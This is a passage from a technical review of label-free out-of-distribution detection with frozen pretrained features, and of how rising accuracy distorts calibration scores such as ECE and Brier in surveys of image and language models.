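Barkley and colleagues trained detectors only on unlabelled reference inputs, using frozen representations, the internal features of a pretrained model whose weights stay unchanged. The study covers 59 pairings of model and task, 51 with images and 8 with text. To compare sizes, they used the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, and the 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameter versions of the language model Qwen3.

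The first detector is a simplified Mahalanobis distance. The original version measures the distance to the nearest class mean, so it needs labels. The label-free version fits one mean and one covariance matrix to the features $z_1,\dots,z_N$ of all the reference inputs:

$$\mu=\frac1N\sum_i z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top+\lambda I,\qquad S(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

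The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. A high score means that an input lies far from the reference data as a whole, so an input in an empty gap between two clusters of reference features can still get a low score.

The second detector, ReSCOPED, examines the features locally. A small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, learns to remove noise from the reference features. In doing so it learns an estimate of $s(z)=\nabla \log p(z)$, the direction and rate at which the log density of the features rises most steeply. ReSCOPED compares this slope with the curvature at the same point:

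$$T(z)=\frac{\|s(z)\|^2}{\kappa(z)},\qquad \kappa(z)=-\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\nabla_z s(z)\bigr).$$

The numerator and denominator have the same average over the reference distribution. For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, $s(z)=-z$ and $\kappa(z)=d$, so $T(z)=\|z\|^2/d$, which is close to 1 for typical points. The typical value of $T$ can be different for real features, so ReSCOPED records the distribution of $T$ over the reference data and flags inputs whose value is rare there, whether high or low.

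Barkley and colleagues chose the detector's noise level using one task, distinguishing house numbers from photographs of faces, and kept it for all the others. That task is also one of the nine small-image tests, but this is a minor flaw because performance varied little over a broad range of noise levels.

### Detection by model size

The table gives AUROCs for the label-free Mahalanobis score first, then for ReSCOPED. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD image sets for it. CLINC150 contains requests to a virtual assistant, and the outliers are requests outside the assistant's supported topics. SST contains film reviews, and the outliers are texts from other collections.

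| Reference data and outliers | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.4% / 86.4% | 92.3% / 91.9% | 97.0% / 96.9% |
| DINOv3: CIFAR-10, house numbers | 99.7% / 99.4% | 99.0% / 96.8% | 98.3% / 96.9% |
| DINOv3: ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | 71.4% / 61.7% | 79.5% / 82.9% | 86.5% / 85.5% |
| DINOv3: ImageNet-200, NINCO | 70.0% / 61.2% | 80.0% / 83.8% | 90.8% / 91.0% |
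| Qwen3: CLINC150 | 85.6% / 85.6% | 86.7% / 86.1% | 90.3% / 90.0% |
| Qwen3: SST | 93.9% / 76.4% | 93.4% / 87.6% | 95.1% / 94.9% |

On ImageNet-200, the average difference between the detectors shrank from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then to 0.5. The Mahalanobis score did better with the small model, and ReSCOPED did better with the base model. On SST, the difference fell from 17.5 points to 0.2. Barkley and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on how the pretrained model arranges its features, and that both kinds of detector can use a good arrangement.

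They also reversed the first task, using CIFAR-100 as the reference data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. ReSCOPED on the large DINOv3 model reached 94.3% without class labels or fine-tuning, close to the 96% that Fort and colleagues' vision transformer reached with both. This is good evidence that near-OOD detection on small images no longer requires fine-tuning.

Over the nine small-image tasks, the Mahalanobis score's average AUROC rose from 98.4% with the small model to 99.4% with the large one, but the whole gain came from one task, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The small model already scored at least 99.7% on each of the other eight, and their average fell slightly with the large model.

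Newer models weren't always better either. Among base-sized models, the Mahalanobis score detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 95.2% on DINOv2 features but only 92.3% on DINOv3 features. On SST, it did better with BERT, an older and much smaller language model, than with the largest Qwen3 (96.5% against 95.1%). Barkley and colleagues attribute the improvements to better representations, but they have no measure of representation quality apart from the model's size and generation, so it is hard to predict which pretrained model will detect best on a new task.

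### Why distance and uncertainty can miss unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues object that the two most common kinds of detector don't measure what OOD detection is supposed to establish, which is whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the reference data, and logit-based detectors measure how unsure a classifier is about the label.

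Their small network classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its Mahalanobis score detected dogs barely better than chance because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. A better formula would not help much. If a dog and a cat have the same features, any score computed from those features, including softmax probabilities, is the same for both.

Detectors that rely on a classifier's uncertainty can fail even when unfamiliar inputs have different features from familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier should be unsure about them even though they are familiar. Li and colleagues found that logit-based detectors had an AUROC of around 60% when separating only these photographs from the outliers in ImageNet-OOD. A classifier can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs: a network trained on cars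 and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

Adding a class for "anything else" and training it on examples of outliers works only if someone can anticipate what the outliers will look like. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to detect hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

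Modelling the reference data directly does not avoid this dependence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is an outlier are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})},$$

where ID stands for the reference distribution. A density model estimates only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, the reference data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers follow one with mean 2 and the same spread. A correct model of the reference data flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. But all the useful evidence is on the right. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it a terrible description of the reference data, yet it now ranks inputs by how far right they lie, and the AUROC rises to 92%, the best possible.

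This criticism applies to both label-free detectors. The Mahalanobis score amounts to fitting a single normal distribution to the features. For ReSCOPED, the problem is that "typical" can be defined in more than one way. For a standard normal distribution, $T$ depends only on the length of the feature vector, so an input with an ordinary length and a very unusual direction would pass. Li and colleagues make a similar argument about typicality in general, noting that the origin looks highly atypical by its length but perfectly typical by the average of its coordinates.

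### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues studied how much these problems matter for large networks by using an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both the reference images and the actual outliers, and tested on held-out examples of each. A real detector has no access to the outliers in advance, so the oracle approximates the best result any detector could get from those features.

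They then split the Mahalanobis score's error into parts. Let $A$ stand for AUROC, and let $A_{\text{selected}}$ be the Mahalanobis score's AUROC when it uses only the most helpful directions among the features. The error is

$$1-A_{\text{Maha}}=\underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other error}}.$$

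To find the helpful directions, they combined the familiar and unfamiliar features and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC.

Irrelevant features can make outliers harder to detect. Suppose a model has 1,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on familiar inputs, and the outliers differ only by a shift of five standard deviations in one feature. That feature alone separates the two groups with an AUROC above 99.9%. The Mahalanobis score, however, sums the squares of all 1,000 features. The shift adds an average of only 25 to a sum that already has a standard deviation of about 45 on familiar inputs, so the AUROC falls to about 65%. Keeping only 32 features, including the shifted one, would raise it to about 96%.

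In four networks trained on ImageNet, selecting the helpful directions improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, this selection accounted for almost all of the error that the oracle avoided. However, the helpful directions depended on the outliers. The directions that Li and colleagues chose to detect ImageNet-OOD made the score much worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. So an engineer who doesn't know what the outliers will be can't select the right directions beforehand.

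Li and colleagues call the oracle's own error irreducible, which is slightly too strong. A linear classifier can miss differences that a non-linear one would find, and wrongly labelled test images would add errors. The gap between a detector and the oracle measures how much useful information in the features the detector misses. It would be unfair to expect a detector to recover all of it, because part of the gap comes from not knowing the outliers, which limits any detection method.

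### Larger models and the remaining error

To see whether scale removes these errors, Li and colleagues repeated the test on twelve models. The smallest was an 18-layer ResNet, and the largest was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million images. For each model, they used the best of six detectors.

With ImageNet as the reference data and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, the error from indistinguishable features fell very slowly as models grew and was still over 5% in the largest model. The best detector stayed well below the oracle at every model size. Selecting the helpful directions would have closed much of the gap, so even the largest model's features contained information about the outliers that the detectors did not use. The gap from irrelevant features also persisted on textures and photographs of plants and animals.

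The twelve models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size, so comparing models within a family shows the effect of size more clearly. The table does this with Li and colleagues' results for maximum softmax probability. It gives the share of texture images that each classifier accepted as familiar, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
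|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 18 and 50 layers | 71.0% | 66.2% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet, small and base | 67.2% | 58.6% |
| Vision transformer with DINO pretraining, small and base | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| Vision transformer with CLIP pretraining, base and large | 65.7% | 54.3% |
| Vision transformer with DINOv2 pretraining, base and giant | 53.5% | 48.0% |
| ConvNeXt V2, base and large | 53.0% | 55.1% |

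The larger model was better in five of the six families, by 5 to 11 points. But the giant DINOv2 model still accepted almost half of the textures, even though they look quite different from photographs of objects. Using the largest logit as the score reduced this to 34%, so the choice of detector mattered even for the largest model in the test.

### How far the two studies conflict

Li and colleagues recommend extensive pretraining over many classes to anyone who wants to use a classifier for OOD detection, so they do not dispute that scale helps. Their dog example has little bearing on DINOv3, whose training was not limited to the reference classes. The disagreement is about how much error remains after pretraining and whether the choice of detector matters.

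Part of the difference comes from the test data. Most of the small-image tasks in Barkley and colleagues' study were nearly solved with the smallest DINOv3 model. On the study's hardest image tasks, the two detectors averaged AUROCs of 88.7% and 88.2% with the large model, so they still ranked more than a tenth of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order. ImageNet-OOD may be harder still because its reference data cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 200.

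The studies also measure different gaps. Barkley and colleagues compared two detectors with each other, while Li and colleagues compared the best detector with the oracle. Two detectors can agree closely while both fall far short of what the features allow. In the example with 1,000 features, any two scores that weight every feature equally will miss most of the same outliers. Both detectors reach about 88% on ImageNet-200, and they may do no better because the features do not separate the images, or because both detectors give too little weight to the features that do. Training an oracle on the DINOv3 features would help settle this, but neither study did so.

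Some evidence falls between the two positions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested frozen base-sized vision transformers on the full ImageNet. They scored each input by its distance to its nearest neighbours among the reference features. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector using DINOv2 features also accepted 29% of the outliers, averaged over four sets. This was comparable to a more complex method with training on ImageNet, but it is still far from a solution. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four sets, which supports leaving a good representation frozen.

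Zhao and colleagues also report that the same detector accepted only 8.9% of the outliers in NINCO and a second set, both of which they describe as more challenging. That result is hard to reconcile with the 80% AUROC that Barkley and colleagues measured on NINCO using the Mahalanobis score and a newer model of the same size. The two studies used different detectors and reference data, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but the 8.9% needs confirmation.

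The image studies support the claim that better pretrained features reduce OOD errors. They do not show that detector choice becomes unimportant in general, because Barkley and colleagues compared only two detectors and acknowledge that other kinds may behave differently.

### Large language models

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, tested larger language models than Barkley and colleagues did, using frozen LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The far-OOD tests used film reviews (SST-2) or newsgroup posts as reference data and took outliers from other datasets. The near-OOD tests used banking or travel requests from CLINC150, with half of the request types as reference data and the other half as outliers. For example, requests to transfer money might be in the reference data, and questions about a bank balance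 might be outliers.

Cosine distance was the best detector overall. It compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. The table lists its AUROC first, then the AUROC of maximum softmax probability.

| LLaMA model | Film reviews (far-OOD) | Banking requests (near-OOD) | Travel requests (near-OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 99.0% / 90.5% | 89.1% / 72.0% | 88.7% / 58.4% |
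| 13 billion | 99.0% / 93.9% | 90.3% / 73.9% | 92.2% / 63.9% |
| 30 billion | 99.1% / 88.1% | 91.0% / 73.3% | 92.8% / 65.0% |
| 65 billion | 99.0% / 77.6% | 95.6% / 82.3% | 97.6% / 73.9% |

Cosine distance detected far-OOD texts almost perfectly at every model size. Near-OOD detection improved with scale, with the largest gains between 30 and 65 billion parameters. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar requests, the share of unfamiliar travel requests accepted fell from 74% with the smallest model to 8% with the largest. For banking requests, it fell from 59% to 20%. Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning considerably improved near-OOD detection, including in the smaller models.

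The choice between cosine distance and softmax probability mattered at least as much in the larger models. On film reviews, cosine distance's lead widened from 8.5 to 21.4 points. The test put softmax probability at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues read it from the first token of each class name in a model that had not been trained on the task. Still, a developer who chose softmax probability assuming that detectors converge would have got much worse detection.

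The Mahalanobis score and cosine distance already performed similarly at 7 billion parameters, with AUROCs of 89.5% and 88.7% on travel requests. At 65 billion they were slightly further apart, at 95.9% and 97.6%. The convergence that Barkley and colleagues found on SST may therefore reflect ReSCOPED's weakness on small models more than a general effect of scale.

The LLaMA models date from 2023, and the largest Qwen3 model that Barkley and colleagues tested has 4 billion parameters. Neither study shows how well a much larger recent model would separate closely related requests.

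### What counts as unfamiliar after web-scale pretraining

In all these experiments, researchers chose a reference dataset and called everything else unfamiliar. A language model pretrained on web text has almost certainly processed many questions about bank balances. Such questions count as out-of-distribution only because the reference dataset doesn't include them.

This definition is practical because a detector needs examples from the task but no access to the pretraining data. Barkley and colleagues suggest using ReSCOPED to screen prompts before a language model begins to answer. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, it adds about 5.4 milliseconds, but its scores are unstable during the first few words of a prompt. This screening could limit a banking assistant to banking questions, but it would also reject requests that the model could answer correctly. A general-purpose assistant also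 has no natural reference set to compare prompts with.

Even with a reference set, someone has to decide which differences matter. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats each make up half of the photographs and all breeds within a species are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of every breed will treat each dog as 100 times less probable than each cat. This difference doesn't help flag other animals, because only the broad categories "dog" and "cat" matter for that task. Larger models may learn finer distinctions, but pretraining doesn't determine whether a new breed should count as unfamiliar.

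The alternative is to call an input unfamiliar if it differs from everything in the model's training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define this separately for each stage of training. An input $x$ is out-of-distribution for stage $k$ if it is improbable under that stage's data, for instance if

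$$p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x)<\tau_k$$

for some threshold $\tau_k$. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary by the standard of the pretraining data but unlike any example from post-training. If the model then fails, it probably has the knowledge but does not follow the instruction, so more facts in the prompt would not help.

Outsiders often can't apply this definition because, as Wang and colleagues point out, developers of proprietary models may release only summary statistics about their pretraining data, or nothing at all. This rules out detectors that compare inputs with training examples.

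*Contextures* (2025) argues that pretraining sets are so large that a test sample is very unlikely to be missing from them, so it is enough to study changes in how common different kinds of data are. Wang and colleagues give counterexamples, such as private documents and events after pretraining. A question about yesterday's election can have familiar words and a familiar form even though the model has never had access to the answer. Feature-based detectors may well miss such cases because only the answer is new.

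Unknown pretraining data also make benchmark results harder to interpret. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that a pretrained model's drop in performance on new data reflects how those data differ from its training and pretraining data combined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the goals or the form of interaction change. The same doubt applies to OOD detection with DINOv3, since Barkley and colleagues did not test whether its pretraining images included the kinds of object later used as outliers.

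Some researchers use OOD methods on language models to detect wrong answers rather than unfamiliar prompts. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats next-token prediction as classification, with the vocabulary as the classes, and adapts OOD detectors to find hallucinations, or false statements, in answers that require reasoning. The detectors need no training and only one sampled answer, and the paper reports strong accuracy. But it tests whether the detectors identify wrong answers, so a good result would be evidence of discrimination and would not show that the model can recognise unfamiliar inputs.

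## Surveys of many models, and the effect of accuracy on calibration scores

A model that gives every answer 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.40 if half of its answers are right, 0.20 if 70% are right and 0.02 if 88% are right. This twentyfold improvement comes entirely from higher accuracy. The model's AUROC is 50% in all three cases, because right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

For a model with accuracy $a$ and constant confidence $q$, both common calibration scores depend only on these two numbers:

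$$\text{ECE} = |a-q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1-2q).$$

| Accuracy, with confidence always at 90% | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 88% | 0.02 | 0.106 | 50% |
| 98% | 0.08 | 0.026 | 50% |

In the last row the ECE gets worse again, because the model has become underconfident, while the Brier score keeps improving.

A model that assigns its answers 90% confidence and gets 88% of them right is well calibrated by definition, and its confidence gives users a fair idea of its average accuracy. But this match depends on the difficulty of the test and would disappear on harder questions. Surveys of dozens or hundreds of released models often find lower calibration error in the more accurate ones, but the calibration score alone doesn't show whether those models are better at judging their own answers.

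### Fixed confidence in small language models

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found something close to this example in real models. Shen asked eleven instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for an answer letter and a confidence score out of 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on each test. The table gives the results for one family.

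| Qwen2.5 model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 33.7% | 0.497 | 52.2% | 22.4% | 0.631 | 47.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 49.2% | 42.9% | 0.412 | 49.5% |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 55.4% | 59.0% | 0.389 | 53.7% |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 57.9% | 69.2% | 0.211 | 58.1% |
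| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 65.5% | 78.5% | 0.129 | 62.9% |

A model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. On TruthfulQA, the sum stays between 84% and 98% for all five models, while accuracy rises from 22% to 79%. Shen concludes that calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence.

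The larger Qwen models' confidence was somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from about 50% to between 63% and 66%. But this gain was modest compared with the fall in ECE, and it did not appear everywhere. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly and had an ECE of only 0.068, yet its AUROC was 50.9%, so on that test it behaved almost exactly like the model that always gives 90% confidence. On TruthfulQA, where it was less accurate and worse calibrated, its AUROC was 64.0%.

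Errors in a test can also affect calibration scores by changing the measured accuracy. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the right answer was always the first option. A model that tended to choose the first option would have looked accurate, and therefore well calibrated, even if it didn't know the answers. Shen shuffled the options before running the models.

All eleven models were small and were prompted to give an answer and a confidence without reasoning first. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, may vary their confidence more.

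### Comparisons at matched accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, tried to remove the effect of accuracy from comparisons between models. They paired smaller and larger models from three families: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They also compared models with and without a reasoning mode. They used questions from five datasets and measured confidence as a number stated by the model, P(True) or the agreement between sampled answers. Pairs with larger gaps in accuracy tended to have larger gaps in ECE, in favour of the more accurate model (correlation −0.67).

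Their method, ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), repeats each comparison in three ways. The instance-aligned version keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly, so the two models have the same accuracy on those questions. It typically kept 78% of the questions, and never less than 55%.

The distribution-aligned version keeps every answer but changes how much each one counts. If model A has accuracy $a_A$ and model B has a lower accuracy $a_B$, each of A's answers gets the weight

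$$w = \begin{cases} a_B/a_A & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The weighted accuracy of A then equals $a_B$. For example, suppose both models always have 90% confidence, and A is right 88% of the time and B 50%. A's right answers get a weight of 0.57 and its wrong answers get 4.17. Both models then have an ECE of 0.40, so A no longer appears better calibrated than B.

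In the candidate-aligned version, both models judge the same pool of answers, which contains both models' answers to every question. This controls for the possibility that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to recognise than a weaker model's.

A reversal occurs when the model with the better raw score loses under one of these controlled comparisons. Between smaller and larger models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the confidence measure, the score and the type of comparison. Between models with and without reasoning, it reached 65%. The model with the lower raw ECE won all three controlled versions in only 28% of 120 comparisons, but it lost all three in only 10%. Most of the reversals held when Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, so chance does not explain those.

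These results show that many published rankings depend on differences in accuracy, but the controlled rankings are not necessarily right, because matching accuracy after the fact can penalise justified confidence. Suppose model A's confidence is always 90% and it is right 90% of the time, while model B's confidence is always 50% and it is right half the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The distribution-aligned comparison lowers A's accuracy to 50% but leaves its confidence at 90%, so A gets an ECE of 0.40 and B gets 0.

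The instance-aligned comparison can give the opposite result for the same two models. If B is right only on questions that A also gets right, then out of every 100 questions, both models are right on 50 and both are wrong on 10. Accuracy on those 60 questions is 83%, so the gap is 7 points for A and 33 points for B. Yang and colleagues recommend the distribution-aligned version as the default and the instance-aligned one as a check. In 21% of their comparisons, the two versions disagreed about whether a reversal had occurred.

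AUROC is a simpler test of the narrower question of whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Changing the relative weight of right and wrong answers, as the distribution-aligned comparison does, doesn't change AUROC. Accuracy can still affect it, because a weaker model's mistakes may be easier to recognise.

### Correlations between accuracy and calibration

Ren and colleagues measured how closely calibration follows general ability across many models, as part of a wider study of safety benchmarks. To give each language model a capabilities score, they put results from twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning on the same scale and combined them into one number using principal component analysis. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models. They then calculated the rank correlation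 between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, and counted anything below 40% as low.

For calibration, they instead correlated the scores with accuracy on the same test, using MMLU for language models and ImageNet for 44 image classifiers. They reversed the sign of the error measures, so a positive correlation means that more accurate models had lower error.

| Calibration score | Chat models, MMLU | Base models, MMLU | Image classifiers, ImageNet |
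|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The results were similar on two other language datasets and after temperature scaling. Ranking models by Brier score therefore gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The refinement term explains this similarity. For the model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 88% of the time, calibration error contributes only 0.0004 of the Brier score of 0.106.

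Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models because it leaves out the refinement term. This solves only part of the problem, because RMS error can still depend on accuracy. If a model's confidence is always $q$, its RMS error equals $|a-q|$, just like its ECE, so both fall as accuracy $a$ rises towards $q$.

The low correlations for RMS error can be consistent with the strong relation between accuracy and ECE that Yang and colleagues found, because the two studies compared models differently. Yang and colleagues mostly compared pairs within a family, while Ren and colleagues pooled models from many families, whose typical levels of confidence may differ. A pooled correlation can be near zero even if calibration improves with accuracy in every family. The relation can also change direction as accuracy rises. If every model had 70% confidence and their accuracies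 were spread evenly from 50% to 90%, the error would fall to zero and then rise again, and the rank correlation would be about zero.

The pooled result is still evidence against a simple version of the claim that scale improves calibration. If one released language model is more accurate than another, there is little reason to expect its RMS error to be lower. Post-training may be one cause of the differences, since RMS error was on average 11.5% higher in the chat models than in the base models.

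### Surveys of image classifiers

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper by Matthias Minderer and colleagues at Google, examined 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues tested in 2017, so the trend towards overconfidence in newer networks had not continued.

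Model size did not explain the improvement. After temperature scaling, the larger models in most families had slightly higher ECE on ImageNet than the smaller ones, though they were also more accurate. The exception was a family pretrained on billions of social media hashtags, in which larger models had lower ECE and higher accuracy.

The amount of pretraining data did not explain it either. Minderer and colleagues compared residual networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, a 50-layer network had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively, and a 101-layer network had ECEs of 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. These released networks also differed in length of pretraining, so Minderer and colleagues trained new ones, varying only the number of images or only the number of pretraining steps. The number of images had no significant effect.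 Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate but worse calibrated.

Hendrycks and colleagues found a large benefit from pretraining in 2019. The two findings are compatible if pretraining mainly reduces uniform overconfidence, which temperature scaling had already removed here, or if it helps mainly on small target datasets like the ones Hendrycks and colleagues used.

Minderer and colleagues speculated that architecture was the main cause of the differences between families, because the best-calibrated ones did not use convolutions, the local filters of older image networks. But the families also differed in training methods, and a survey of existing models can't separate the effects of training from those of architecture.

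On images altered by blur, pixelation or compression, size had the opposite effect. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the alterations became more severe, but more slowly in larger networks. Calibration and accuracy were also strongly correlated on other unusual images, such as drawings and sculptures of ImageNet's classes. This helps users, but it is also expected if confidence falls too little when images become harder. The network that loses the least accuracy then has the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy, whether or not its confidence is better at separating correct answers from errors.

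The survey also showed that measured ECE is biased. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive measured ECE, because the share of right answers in each bin varies by chance. In a bin of 400 predictions, about the number in each of the survey's 100 bins, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 2 percentage points if half of the predictions are right and 1.2 points if 90% are right. More accurate models therefore get a lower ECE even if all the models are perfectly calibrated, and the bias grows with the number of bins. Among the residual networks, Minderer and colleagues could make the relation between accuracy and ECE positive or negative by changing the number of bins.

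Small differences in calibration may not matter much in practice. Minderer and colleagues compared two residual networks for a hypothetical system that refers its least confident predictions to a person. One network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network performed better overall unless the system referred more than about 70% of its cases. This favours scaling even when it slightly harms calibration, although the result could change if confident errors were especially harmful.

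Galil and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, surveyed 523 ImageNet classifiers and measured discrimination as well as calibration. A subset of vision transformers did best. One of them was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% accurate on the most confident 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, did not reach even 95% accuracy on its most confident predictions, however small the share of images. Its overall accuracy would not reveal this failure.

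An earlier version of the survey, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), covered 484 classifiers and described vision transformers as by far the best architecture on every measure. The later version reports an advantage for only some vision transformers, so architecture alone does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates.

Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) make the strongest claim for scale in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models, with 3 million to 600 million parameters, on five datasets and tested them on kinds of image left out of fine-tuning. For example, a model might learn to classify photographs, cartoons and paintings, then be tested on sketches. The classes stayed the same, so this tested accuracy and calibration under a change of style,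 not OOD detection. Larger models and larger pretraining datasets generally gave both higher accuracy and lower ECE.

This matches what Minderer and colleagues found about size on altered images, but not what they found about pretraining data. Their networks were fine-tuned on more than a million images, and their test images resembled the fine-tuning data. Pretraining data may matter more when the fine-tuning set is small and the test images look different. The results also differ for MLP-Mixers, which were among the best-calibrated models in 2021 but an exception to the trend in the later study.

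The accuracy gains in the later study were large enough to account for much of the improvement in ECE. On a dataset of household and office objects, a standard ResNet-50 had 62.7% accuracy on the new styles, and a large vision transformer had 87.4%. If both models had an average confidence of 90%, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 27 points for the ResNet-50 and less than 3 for the transformer. Naganuma and colleagues warn that a model which has learned nothing can also have a low ECE. For example, a classifier that guesses at random among seven classes, with one-seventh confidence in each guess, is perfectly calibrated. Naganuma and colleagues therefore advise comparing ECE mainly among accurate models, which excludes such classifiers but doesn't remove the effect of accuracy among the rest.

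### Surveys of language models

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 language models with up to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It measured confidence in three ways: the average token probability in the response, a number the model gave for its confidence, and the strength of hedging words such as "probably" and "might", as judged by another language model.

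Larger models generally had lower ECE and higher AUROC. The AUROC trend is more informative, because ECE can fall simply because accuracy moves closer to a fixed level of confidence, which would not raise AUROC. However, accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but was poorly calibrated, while Qwen3-235B-A22B was less accurate but had more reliable confidence.

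Released models differ in training data, architecture and post-training as well as size, so the general trend across 80 models can't be attributed to size. The models also aren't fully independent, because those from the same developer often share data and methods. Tao and colleagues therefore looked separately at Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which went through similar training. The two smallest were often close to random guessing, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did best, but the gains levelled off and the 8-billion-parameter model was sometimes competitive. This supports the trend that Kadavath and colleagues found in their four base models, though most of the benefit may come at fairly modest sizes.

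Smaller models often had higher AUROC than larger ones when uncertainty was measured by hedging words. Tao and colleagues traced this to small models that did not follow the instructions. The judge treated these models' malformed responses as highly uncertain, and many of those responses were also wrong. The score therefore identified some errors correctly without showing that the small models had any sense of their own uncertainty.

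A different weakness of the average token probability is that it depends on the wording as well as the answer. A model may have a low ECE on this measure only because the typical predictability of its sentences happens to be close to its accuracy.

A newer comparison, *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ranked 15 frontier models by the Brier score of their stated confidence on 200 private questions. Larger models and more reasoning generally gave better scores, but newer models were not always better than older ones. The general trend is weak evidence about calibration because higher accuracy itself tends to improve the Brier score. However, the most accurate model did not have the best score, so it must have lost the advantage of its accuracy through badly chosen confidence.

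Several of the 15 models also did worse than a baseline of random guesses with matching confidence, despite reasonable accuracy. For example, on a question with four options, a random guess at 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.19, while the model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time scores a worse 0.25.

### Hard and easy questions

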